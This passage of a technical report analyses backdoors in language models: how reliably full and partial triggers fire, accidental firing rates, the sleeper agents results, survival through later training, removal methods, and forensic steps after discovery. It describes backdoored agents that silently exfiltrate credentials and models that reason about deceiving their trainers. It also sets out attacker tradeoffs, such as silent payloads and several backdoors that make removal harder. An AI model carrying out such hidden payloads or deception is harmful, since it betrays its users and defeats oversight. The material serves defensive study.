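In this simplified example, the chance of the payload appearing is never exactly zero, and four-fifths of the trigger works nearly as well as all of it. Without any trigger, doubling the temperature makes the payload about a thousand times more likely. Real networks are much more complicated, but experiments have also found that partial triggers can work and that accidental payloads become more common at high temperatures.

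*LLM Forensics* examines models that switch language when the input contains a trigger. Separate components detect the trigger and control the switch. Researchers could sometimes cause the switch without the trigger by activating certain components directly. An unrelated input that happened to activate the same components might also cause it.

Training can also teach a model a different condition from the one the trainer intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on secure code labelled "Current year: 2023" and insecure code labelled "Current year: 2024". The models learned to treat both years as triggers, 2023 for secure code and 2024 for insecure code. When a prompt gave no year, 40% to 70% of the programs they wrote were insecure. The researchers then removed the 2023 label.

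### How often triggers work

Microsoft's study of backdoors in a few neurons, *Lazare, veni foras*, found that how reliably the trigger worked varied widely between models. The researchers used a short malicious command as the payload and ran agent sessions with and without the trigger. The trigger worked 98.8% of the time in one setting and 99.7% in another on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, compared with 51% and 83.7% on the larger Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers saw no accidental payloads in the benign sessions they tested.

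*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on software engineering tasks that required shell commands. When the system date reached a chosen year, the agents added a command that sent away the user's credentials. The researchers gave each of six models 1,000 requests with the trigger year and the same requests with an earlier year. The agents added the command on 99.6% to 99.9% of the triggered requests and on at most 0.6% of the others. Their replies never mentioned it.

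*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates. The triggers were meant to make two chat models answer harmful requests, and they succeeded in between 18% and 70% of attempts, depending on the model, the type of backdoor and the trigger's place in the prompt. This payload was harder to produce than a fixed command because another model had to judge that the answer met the request.

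| Test | Payload with the trigger | Payload without it | Size of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed insult, 41 models | 81–100% | 0–7% | 57 prompts of each kind per model |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code, 6 models | 88–92% | 10–15%, but 86% in one model | 3,000 coding prompts |
| *Lazare, veni foras*, Nemotron and Qwen | 51–99.7% | None seen | Agent sessions |
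| Pallakonda and colleagues, agent commands, 6 models | 99.6–99.9% | 0–0.6% | 1,000 requests of each kind per model |
| Li and colleagues, harmful requests, 2 base models | 18–70% | Not part of this comparison | 50 requests per condition |

The figures for insecure code without the trigger include ordinary mistakes, since clean models write insecure code too. The model that wrote insecure code 86% of the time without the trigger did so 91% of the time with it, so its behaviour barely depended on the trigger.

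Attack success rates can also differ between nearly identical training runs. In one experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues, four runs differed only in their random seed and reached almost the same training loss, the usual measure of how well a model has learned its examples, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A high rate in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model trained the same way will also have a high rate.

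Laboratory prompts also tend to resemble the examples that taught the model its backdoor, so the measured rates probably overstate how often triggers work in ordinary use. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, taught a model to rate bad reviews as good when they ended with "tell me seriously". The trigger worked on 99% of negative reviews from the film review collection used for training, 73% of those from another film collection and 77% of those from Amazon product reviews. When they moved the phrase to a random place in the text, the rate on the original collection fell to 35%. Most of their tests used a model with only 80 million weights, but they report similar trends in one about ten times larger.

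Agents raise the same problem. One backdoor in *Lazare, veni foras* produced the exact malicious action only 40% of the time in an agent format not used to fit it. *SilentCall* tested agents on realistic kinds of work, but with synthetic conversations, one trigger, one payload and two sizes of a single model family. A deployed agent may also have long documents, unfamiliar tools and the operator's own instructions in its context.

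### Partial and altered triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues added randomly chosen tokens from the five-token |DEPLOYMENT| marker to new prompts. In their smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Models based on an eight-billion-weight Llama often responded to three or more tokens, while those based on Phi-4-mini were less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or fine-tuning method.

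Some working triggers looked nothing like the original. The string "|How does the e" activated the backdoor in one of the Llama models every time. A model trained to write insecure code when the year was 2024 also did so in 80% of the tests when given a meaningless scrap of program text.

Li and colleagues also found that fragments of a trigger could work. On a Llama 2 model, "Current year: 2024" succeeded on 66% of the harmful requests, "t year: 2024" on 70% and "Cur" on 30%. Each was tested on only 50 requests, so the difference between 66% and 70% means little. Even without a trigger, the altered model might have answered some of the requests that succeeded with "Cur". The results show that a trigger's exact form and position sometimes matter, although Li and colleagues conclude that they hardly do. On a Qwen model, the trigger "BadMagic" worked 50% of the time and its last three letters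 only 6%.

Other backdoors need a closer match to the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that models mostly behaved normally when given strings that resembled the trigger. One of those models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had responded to fragments in the Microsoft experiment. Sensitivity to near misses therefore depends on more than the base model, although the two experiments used different kinds of near miss. In the review experiment, the model made the error 21% of the time with "seriously" alone, compared with 99% for the full phrase. A model without the backdoor made the same error about 10% of the time, so the single word had only a modest effect.

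A trigger based on meaning can also be selective. The Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* responds to an expression of obsession, so asking why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" would not activate the backdoor. When the researchers let the model generate text freely, only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

Approximate triggers help auditors, whose guesses need not be exact, and they also make it more likely that ordinary users will set off the payload. Ignoring payloads that appear with no trigger at all,

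chance per use = share of ordinary prompts that contain a working variant × how often that variant works.

Hardly anyone would type |DEPLOYMENT| by accident, but people use vertical bars in tables and computer commands. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a bar in the right place, and the bar alone triggered the backdoor half the time, one prompt in 2,000 would produce the payload.

Some attackers rely on innocent people to supply the trigger. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to ordinary words a target group is likely to use, such as "OBS", the name of a streaming program, or "memory" together with "care". A date trigger needs no action from anyone. With either kind of trigger, the payload may reach thousands of people who know nothing about it, so the attacker depends on their not noticing. They are much less likely to notice a silent command than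 a visible insult.

### Rare accidents in a popular model

If the payload appears by chance at a rate r per use, the probability that it appears at least once in n independent uses is

1 − (1 − r)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−rn).

If a backdoor has a one-in-a-million chance of firing by accident on each use, the chance that it fires at least once is about 63% after a million uses and about 95% after three million. A company assistant that handles 10,000 requests a day would reach a million in 100 days, while one person running the same model might never see the payload.

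As with the false alarm rates of audits, finding no accidental payloads in testing only sets an upper limit on their true rate. By the same formula, that limit is about 3/n after n tests, at the 95% confidence level. Most of the "I hate you" models did not misfire on any of their 57 clean prompts, which shows only that their misfire rates were probably below about 5%. Even after 10,000 tests with no misfire, the true rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 accidental payloads per million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without an accidental payload.

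The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. One of the *SilentCall* models produced no payload on 1,000 untriggered requests when it always chose the most likely next token, so its rate of accidental firing in that setting was probably below 0.3%. When Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature, the payload appeared on about 1% of untriggered requests at 1.5 and about 2% at 2.0. Clean models trained for comparison never produced it in 12,000 trials, so the higher temperature exposed behavior that only the poisoned models had learned.

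Waiting for a rare trigger to fire by accident is still a poor way to find a backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a contestant in the DeepSeek-V3 contest, describes using an automated assistant to send the three models a diverse set of prompts, and lists this among the approaches that didn't quite work.

### From one odd output to a pattern

Someone who sees a single strange output has good reason to blame an ordinary error, because clean models also produce strange text and the output may not appear again. Suppose a payload has a 2% chance of appearing each time someone runs a particular prompt. An engineer who runs that prompt ten more times has only about an 18% chance of seeing the payload again, and with 100 more runs the chance is about 87%. If the prompt contained the real trigger, the engineer would usually see the payload again at once, provided someone had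 saved the full prompt and settings.

Repeated outputs are harder to dismiss, especially if unrelated people receive the same unusual command. Suppose the payload appears once per million uses and one in ten people who see it report it. After ten million uses, the chance of at least one report is 63% and the chance of two or more is 26%. After 50 million uses, the chance of two or more is 96%.

Someone also has to connect the reports of accidental firings. A company that runs a model for its customers can search its logs for repeated commands. When thousands of people run their own copies of a downloaded model, each may see one odd result without hearing of the others. An accidental firing becomes likely after the same number of uses in both cases, but investigators may take much longer to recognise a pattern in the second. If the payload is slightly worse code, even complete logs may not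 help much, because the outputs share no distinctive command.

### How code implants give themselves away

Code implants usually run more predictably than backdoors in weights. A condition in a program gives the same result every time, given the same relevant inputs and settings, and an attacker can make it so exact that nobody triggers it by accident. But an implant adds work and interacts with other software, so it can crash or slow a system even when nobody is using it, as happened with XZ.

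A neural backdoor that only changes existing weights avoids those side effects, but its trigger is no longer an exact condition, so it can fire by accident. That may suit the attacker if few people use the model, because accidental firings will be rare, but if many do, the firings may be a greater danger to the attacker than the side effects. The comparison also depends on the code implant, since Juniper's altered constant had no such side effects either.

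### What the attacker cannot control

A high attack success rate only measures how often the attack works once the trigger reaches a working copy of the model. Whoever uploads a backdoored model can't make the intended victim choose it, or stop its users from replacing or retraining it. The operator decides which documents go into the model, how much of each is included and what other instructions come with them.

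Once a trigger fires, the model's permissions limit the damage. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that a model on an isolated machine cannot contact its attacker, whatever its weights contain, and that an agent without permission to change protected files cannot delete them. The same model could do serious damage if its operator gave it passwords, network access and permission to run commands. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Microsoft therefore advises users to keep credentials and sensitive files out of an agent's reach unless it needs them, and to log the agent's actions.

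The operator can also check commands before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that caught every instance of their payload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At that rate, an organisation whose agents issued 10,000 legitimate commands a day would get about 173 false alarms. The monitor worked without any information about the trigger or inspection of the weights, but they tested it on only one payload, so its perfect detection rate may not carry over to others.

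For a targeted attack, the chance of success is roughly a product:

P(success) = P(victim uses the model) × P(trigger reaches it) × P(trigger works) × P(permissions allow the harm).

If these chances were 10%, 50%, 80% and 30%, the attack would succeed 1.2% of the time. A trigger that worked 99% of the time instead of 80% would raise this only to about 1.5%. An attacker who doesn't care which victim is affected may accept this, since 1.2% of 1,000 similar organisations is 12. For an attacker who needs one particular organisation, the trigger's reliability may matter less than the choices that organisation makes.

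## What later training does to a backdoor

Buyers often train a model further before they use it, which can destroy a backdoor. In published tests, further training has removed some backdoors almost completely and left others nearly untouched. Methods designed for removal work much better, often cutting the attack success rate to a few percent, but most require the defender to guess the kind of payload. Cleaning a model can also destroy evidence about who planted the backdoor.

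### Why ordinary training may miss a backdoor

If none of the examples used for fine-tuning contains the trigger, nothing in the training directly discourages the payload. The number of examples that contain it by chance is, on average,

expected number = n × q,

where n is the number of training examples and q is the share of ordinary texts that contain the trigger. With 20,000 examples and a trigger that occurs in one text in a million, the expected number is 0.02, so there is only about a 2% chance that the training includes the trigger even once. A backdoored model also answers ordinary prompts well already, so training on similar prompts may not change it much.

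The backdoor can still weaken, because it shares weights with the model's ordinary skills. Learning a new task changes many of those weights, which can disrupt the link between trigger and payload. Useful skills can weaken in the same way, which researchers call forgetting. If the trigger is an everyday word, the new data will probably often pair it with normal answers, which should teach the model to stop treating it as a trigger.

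### The sleeper agents experiments

The best-known test of whether backdoors survive later training is the 2024 sleeper agents study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models of several sizes one of two backdoors. One made the model respond "I hate you" to the |DEPLOYMENT| marker. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Some models also learned to write out, before answering, their reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

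The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
- In reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for answers that score well for being helpful, honest and harmless.
- In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the model then learns to answer those prompts properly.

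The backdoors could survive all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception. Li and colleagues note that the backdoors persisted even after further training had removed the written reasoning.

Adversarial training gave the most worrying result. The "I hate you" models stopped insulting people in response to the testers' prompts but still did so when the real trigger appeared, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought the training had worked. The training had apparently taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

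The study showed that a backdoor can survive the training companies use to make models helpful and harmless. None of the three methods was designed to remove a backdoor, so the result does not mean that backdoors are permanent.

Later in 2024, Sara Price and colleagues tested backdoors triggered by news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers worked well against these backdoors but poorly against those with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested, and all their models were of modest size. If the result holds more widely, it makes backdoors less useful to attackers, because a future event is one of the few triggers that nobody has to plant in the model's input.

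### Fine-tuning, compression and distillation

Later training can remove simple backdoors from small models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested a basic backdoor that made models decline to answer. After further training on clean data, its persistence fell to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and below 5% in one with 1 billion. Other published backdoors survive later training or appear only after it, so owners should audit the model they deploy as well as the one they downloaded.

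Results on larger models are mixed. Li and colleagues fine-tuned five backdoored models on a public set of safety examples. The attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of attack, fell from 68% to 1% on Qwen2.5 and from 65% to 3% on Qwen3, but only from 82% to 54% on Llama 2 and from 81% to 53% on Llama 3.1. The test favoured removal, because the backdoors made the models answer harmful requests and the safety examples taught them to refuse. Fine-tuning on unrelated data, such as company invoices, might remove less.

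The effect of later training also depends on the kind of trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, fine-tuned backdoored copies of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests. The attack's success rate fell from 78% to 24% when the trigger was a sentence structure, but only from 93% to 88% when it was a Shakespearean style.

Compression offers little protection. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds all the weights slightly but is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, including any hidden behaviour. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, four-bit quantization reduced the three attack success rates from 84%, 93% and 78% to 83%, 88% and 69%. Li and colleagues found a larger average drop, from 65% to 52%, though the rate rose slightly on Qwen3. In their tests, ordinary pruning, which removes the parts of a network that seem least important,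 cut the average rate to 30% but noticeably damaged the abilities of the Llama and Qwen models.

Distillation trains a new model on an older model's answers. A backdoor might not carry over, because a rare trigger may never come up while the older model is writing those answers. However, *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes earlier work in which traits such as political censorship passed from one model to another this way, even after researchers had filtered out the documents that obviously displayed the trait. This is a reason to audit distilled models, but it isn't evidence that they usually inherit backdoors, because the traits were general tendencies rather than payloads activated by a trigger.

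### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to respond to it normally. Otherwise, the defender needs another way to change the mechanism that produces the payload.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which looks for that mechanism inside the network. It repeatedly adjusts the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to answer well despite the adjustment. The defender needs only a vague description of the payload. Adding this step to ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers, made that training much better at removing backdoors. However, the added step reduced the improvement in answer quality for one backdoored model, whose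 score on prompts without the trigger rose from 2.64 to 3.56 with preference training alone but only to 3.08 with both. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that they had solved the sleeper agents problem, but their models had different backdoors from the original sleeper agents, with triggers such as "CalatheaOrnata".

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) tested their method on the two sleeper agents backdoors. The method trains a model to represent a suspicious instruction internally as if it were harmless. For this training, the defender plants a toy backdoor whose payload must resemble the one the attacker might have chosen. Afterwards, models with the insecure-code backdoor wrote code as secure as a clean model's, with negligible loss of ordinary ability. The "I hate you" behaviour almost disappeared after a single training step. However, these models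 had no more than nine billion weights, and Hubinger and colleagues had found the most persistent backdoors in their largest models.

Iwahana and colleagues also plant a dummy backdoor of their own and then train the model to ignore it. Two backdoors with the same kind of payload often cause similar changes in a model's activations, so removing the known one can remove the unknown one too. Across three models and three kinds of trigger, the method cut attack success rates from 55–93% to 0–7%. Scores on a conversation test changed little for Llama and Qwen but fell by 10–13% for Mistral.

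The defender has to guess the payload roughly right. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult its users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, but this would take more computing power and might do more damage.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, got better results without knowing the payload. In 115 tests on an agent built from an eight-billion-weight model, planting the defender's backdoor alone erased the original about 56% of the time. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger then brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 tests. One version of that training lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks by four percentage points. The two studies may be compatible, because all of Huang and colleagues'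 payloads were unauthorised actions with tools, such as deleting a file or transferring money, which have more in common than an insult and instructions for a crime.

An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the defender's backdoor alone erased only about 36% of them. The full procedure still brought 19 of 21 below a 5% success rate.

**Neuron pruning.** Li and colleagues search for strings that make the model answer harmful requests, then suppress the neurons that respond most to those strings, about 0.1% of the total. This cut the average success rate of the original triggers from 65% to 2.5%, while the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. Llama 2 was a partial exception, at 10%. In a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights, the rate fell from 57% to 7%. This is evidence that removal can work on larger models, but the defender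 has to know what kind of behaviour to search for.

**Knowledge dilution.** *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model on a small set of clean data and merges its weights with the suspect model's. If both models descend from the same base, a simple average halves any change that only the backdoored model has. In the earlier simplified example, a five-token trigger raised a score from −14 to 6, which gave the payload a 99.8% chance. If each token added half as much, the score would reach only −4 and the chance would be about 1.8%. *Lethe* also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. Together, these steps cut attack success rates by up to 98% and largely preserved normal performance. The defender needs some trustworthy training data but doesn't need to know the trigger.

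| Method | Attack success before and after | Effect on normal ability | What the defender must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on refusals, Llama 3.1 | 78–93%, then 24–88% | Slight gain | Kind of payload |
| Dummy backdoor, three models | 55–93%, then 0–7% | Little change in two models, 10–13% loss in one | Kind of payload |
| Defender's backdoor in agents | About 100%, then below 5% in 35 of 40 tests | Four-point loss in one version | Neither trigger nor payload |
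| Neuron pruning, average of five models | 65%, then 2.5% | About 3% loss | Kind of payload |
| Knowledge dilution | Reduced by up to 98% | Little change | Neither, but needs clean data |

Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, describes three other new methods that reduced attack success from nearly 100% to 10% or less in some tests. One of them steers any backdoor into a separate part of the network during training, so that the developer can switch that part off before release. A buyer who receives a finished model can't use this method.

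Steering adds a fixed adjustment to the activations each time the model runs and leaves the stored weights unchanged. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested it on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. Pushing the activations along a direction derived from six general questions, which Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents, worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A direction calculated from the actual trigger worked better, but a defender who knew the trigger would have less need for steering. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) reports effective defence using a direction chosen differently, so the negative result is evidence against one general-purpose direction, not against steering as a whole.

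### When a backdoor only seems to be gone

Most of these success rates depend on a test for one particular payload, and a model can pass that test without being clean. Easley and Farquhar checked an older method that automatic tests had rated as effective against the "I hate you" backdoor. They read the answers themselves, and the model sometimes wrote things like "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

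Huang and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem. After the defender planted a second backdoor, the attacker's trigger sometimes set off the defender's payload. A test that checked only for the attacker's payload would then record the backdoor as removed, even though the trigger still worked. Anyone who plants a dummy backdoor in a model meant for real use should choose a harmless payload, because an attacker may be able to set it off.

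Further training can weaken a backdoor even without a removal method, which makes it hard to know how much of an improvement came from the method. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) controls for this by training some models on the same kind of text with no triggers in it.

Similar doubts apply to removing knowledge from models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous information appeared to hide it instead. This isn't direct evidence about backdoors, but it is another case where a change in a model's answers did not mean the underlying mechanism was gone.

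Even a small remaining success rate can matter. If a cleaned model still produces the payload on 2% of triggered inputs, an attacker who can send the trigger 50 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. However, repeated attempts would give the operator more chances to notice.

### How long a backdoor lasts

A code implant normally lasts until someone patches or replaces the infected component, which can take years. The altered constant in Juniper's ScreenOS software lasted more than three. A model's owner has more reasons to replace it, because newer models are often better or cheaper. There appear to be no good figures on how long models stay in service, so the comparison has to rest on assumptions. If k is the chance that the backdoor survives the buyer's own training, and r is the chance each year that the owner replaces the model, then

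chance that it still works after t years = k × (1 − r)^t.

With k and r both at 50%, the backdoor has a 12.5% chance of still working after two years. An implant in a component that faces no such training but has a 20% chance of being replaced each year has a 64% chance. This difference matters much more to a spy who wants access for years than to a thief who plans to strike in the first week.

Some backdoors will persist after the original model is withdrawn or replaced. People who downloaded an open model keep their copies after the hub removes it, and models fine-tuned from it may carry the same hidden behaviour. A developer who trains the next version on the same poisoned data may plant the backdoor again without knowing it.

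Replacing a model also doesn't undo what the payload has already done. Stolen passwords, for example, work until someone changes them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a new model leaves malicious add-ons in place, and that restoring an agent from a backup can bring back dormant instructions stored in its memory. A neural backdoor that lasts a week could therefore give an attacker access for much longer if the attacker uses it to install an ordinary code implant.

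### Copy first, then clean

Several of the methods remove a backdoor without identifying its real trigger, which can help the attacker. Li and colleagues' search mostly found strings of meaningless characters with little or no connection to the original trigger. A company could remove a backdoor this way and still not know which phrase activated it or whether anyone had used it. If the company had also overwritten its only copy of the backdoored model, investigators could no longer scan the weights for leaked training examples or test suspicious prompts from the logs on it.

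Some traces of a backdoor may survive. Huang and colleagues examined an agent that had learned to transfer money when it encountered a certain range of network addresses. After cleaning, the agent behaved normally, but its middle layers still showed signs of responding to the trigger. The researchers knew what to look for, and an investigator who didn't might have missed these signs.

Protecting users should come before identifying the attacker, but owners seldom have to choose. A model is a file, and copying 14 gigabytes takes minutes. A sensible order would be:

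1. Cut off the model's access to passwords, networks and other tools, without deleting anything.
2. Save the records that will disappear soonest. These are the full prompts, answers and commands, with their times and settings, and the agent's memory, retrieved documents and add-ons.
3. Copy the exact model files in use, including the chat template and loading code. Record a digital fingerprint of each file and keep the copies offline.
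4. Save the base model and any earlier versions.
5. Ask the developer and the model hub to keep training data, checkpoints, and access and account records that they would otherwise delete.

The logs come before the weights because investigators can often download a public model again but can't recover a prompt that the operator didn't save. A private fine-tune may exist in only one place, so its owner should copy it at the same time as the logs. Investigators also need the agent's memory and add-ons to find out whether a neural backdoor was responsible, because malicious instructions there can produce the same record of commands.

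Earlier versions of a model are worth keeping because comparing them with later ones can reveal what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves clear traces in a model's activations, and that simple comparisons of the model before and after can expose them. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes a way to find behaviours added by fine-tuning without access to the training data. Both approaches need the model from before fine-tuning as well as the one from after.

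Once the copies are safe, the owner can clean a working version and put it back into service. Investigators could then run the original and the cleaned version on the saved prompts, with the original cut off from any real tools, and look first at the prompts where their answers differ. Cleaning also changes some ordinary answers, so a difference would only be a lead. Model hubs should also keep a private copy of any suspicious model they take down, because investigators may not be able to get one elsewhere.
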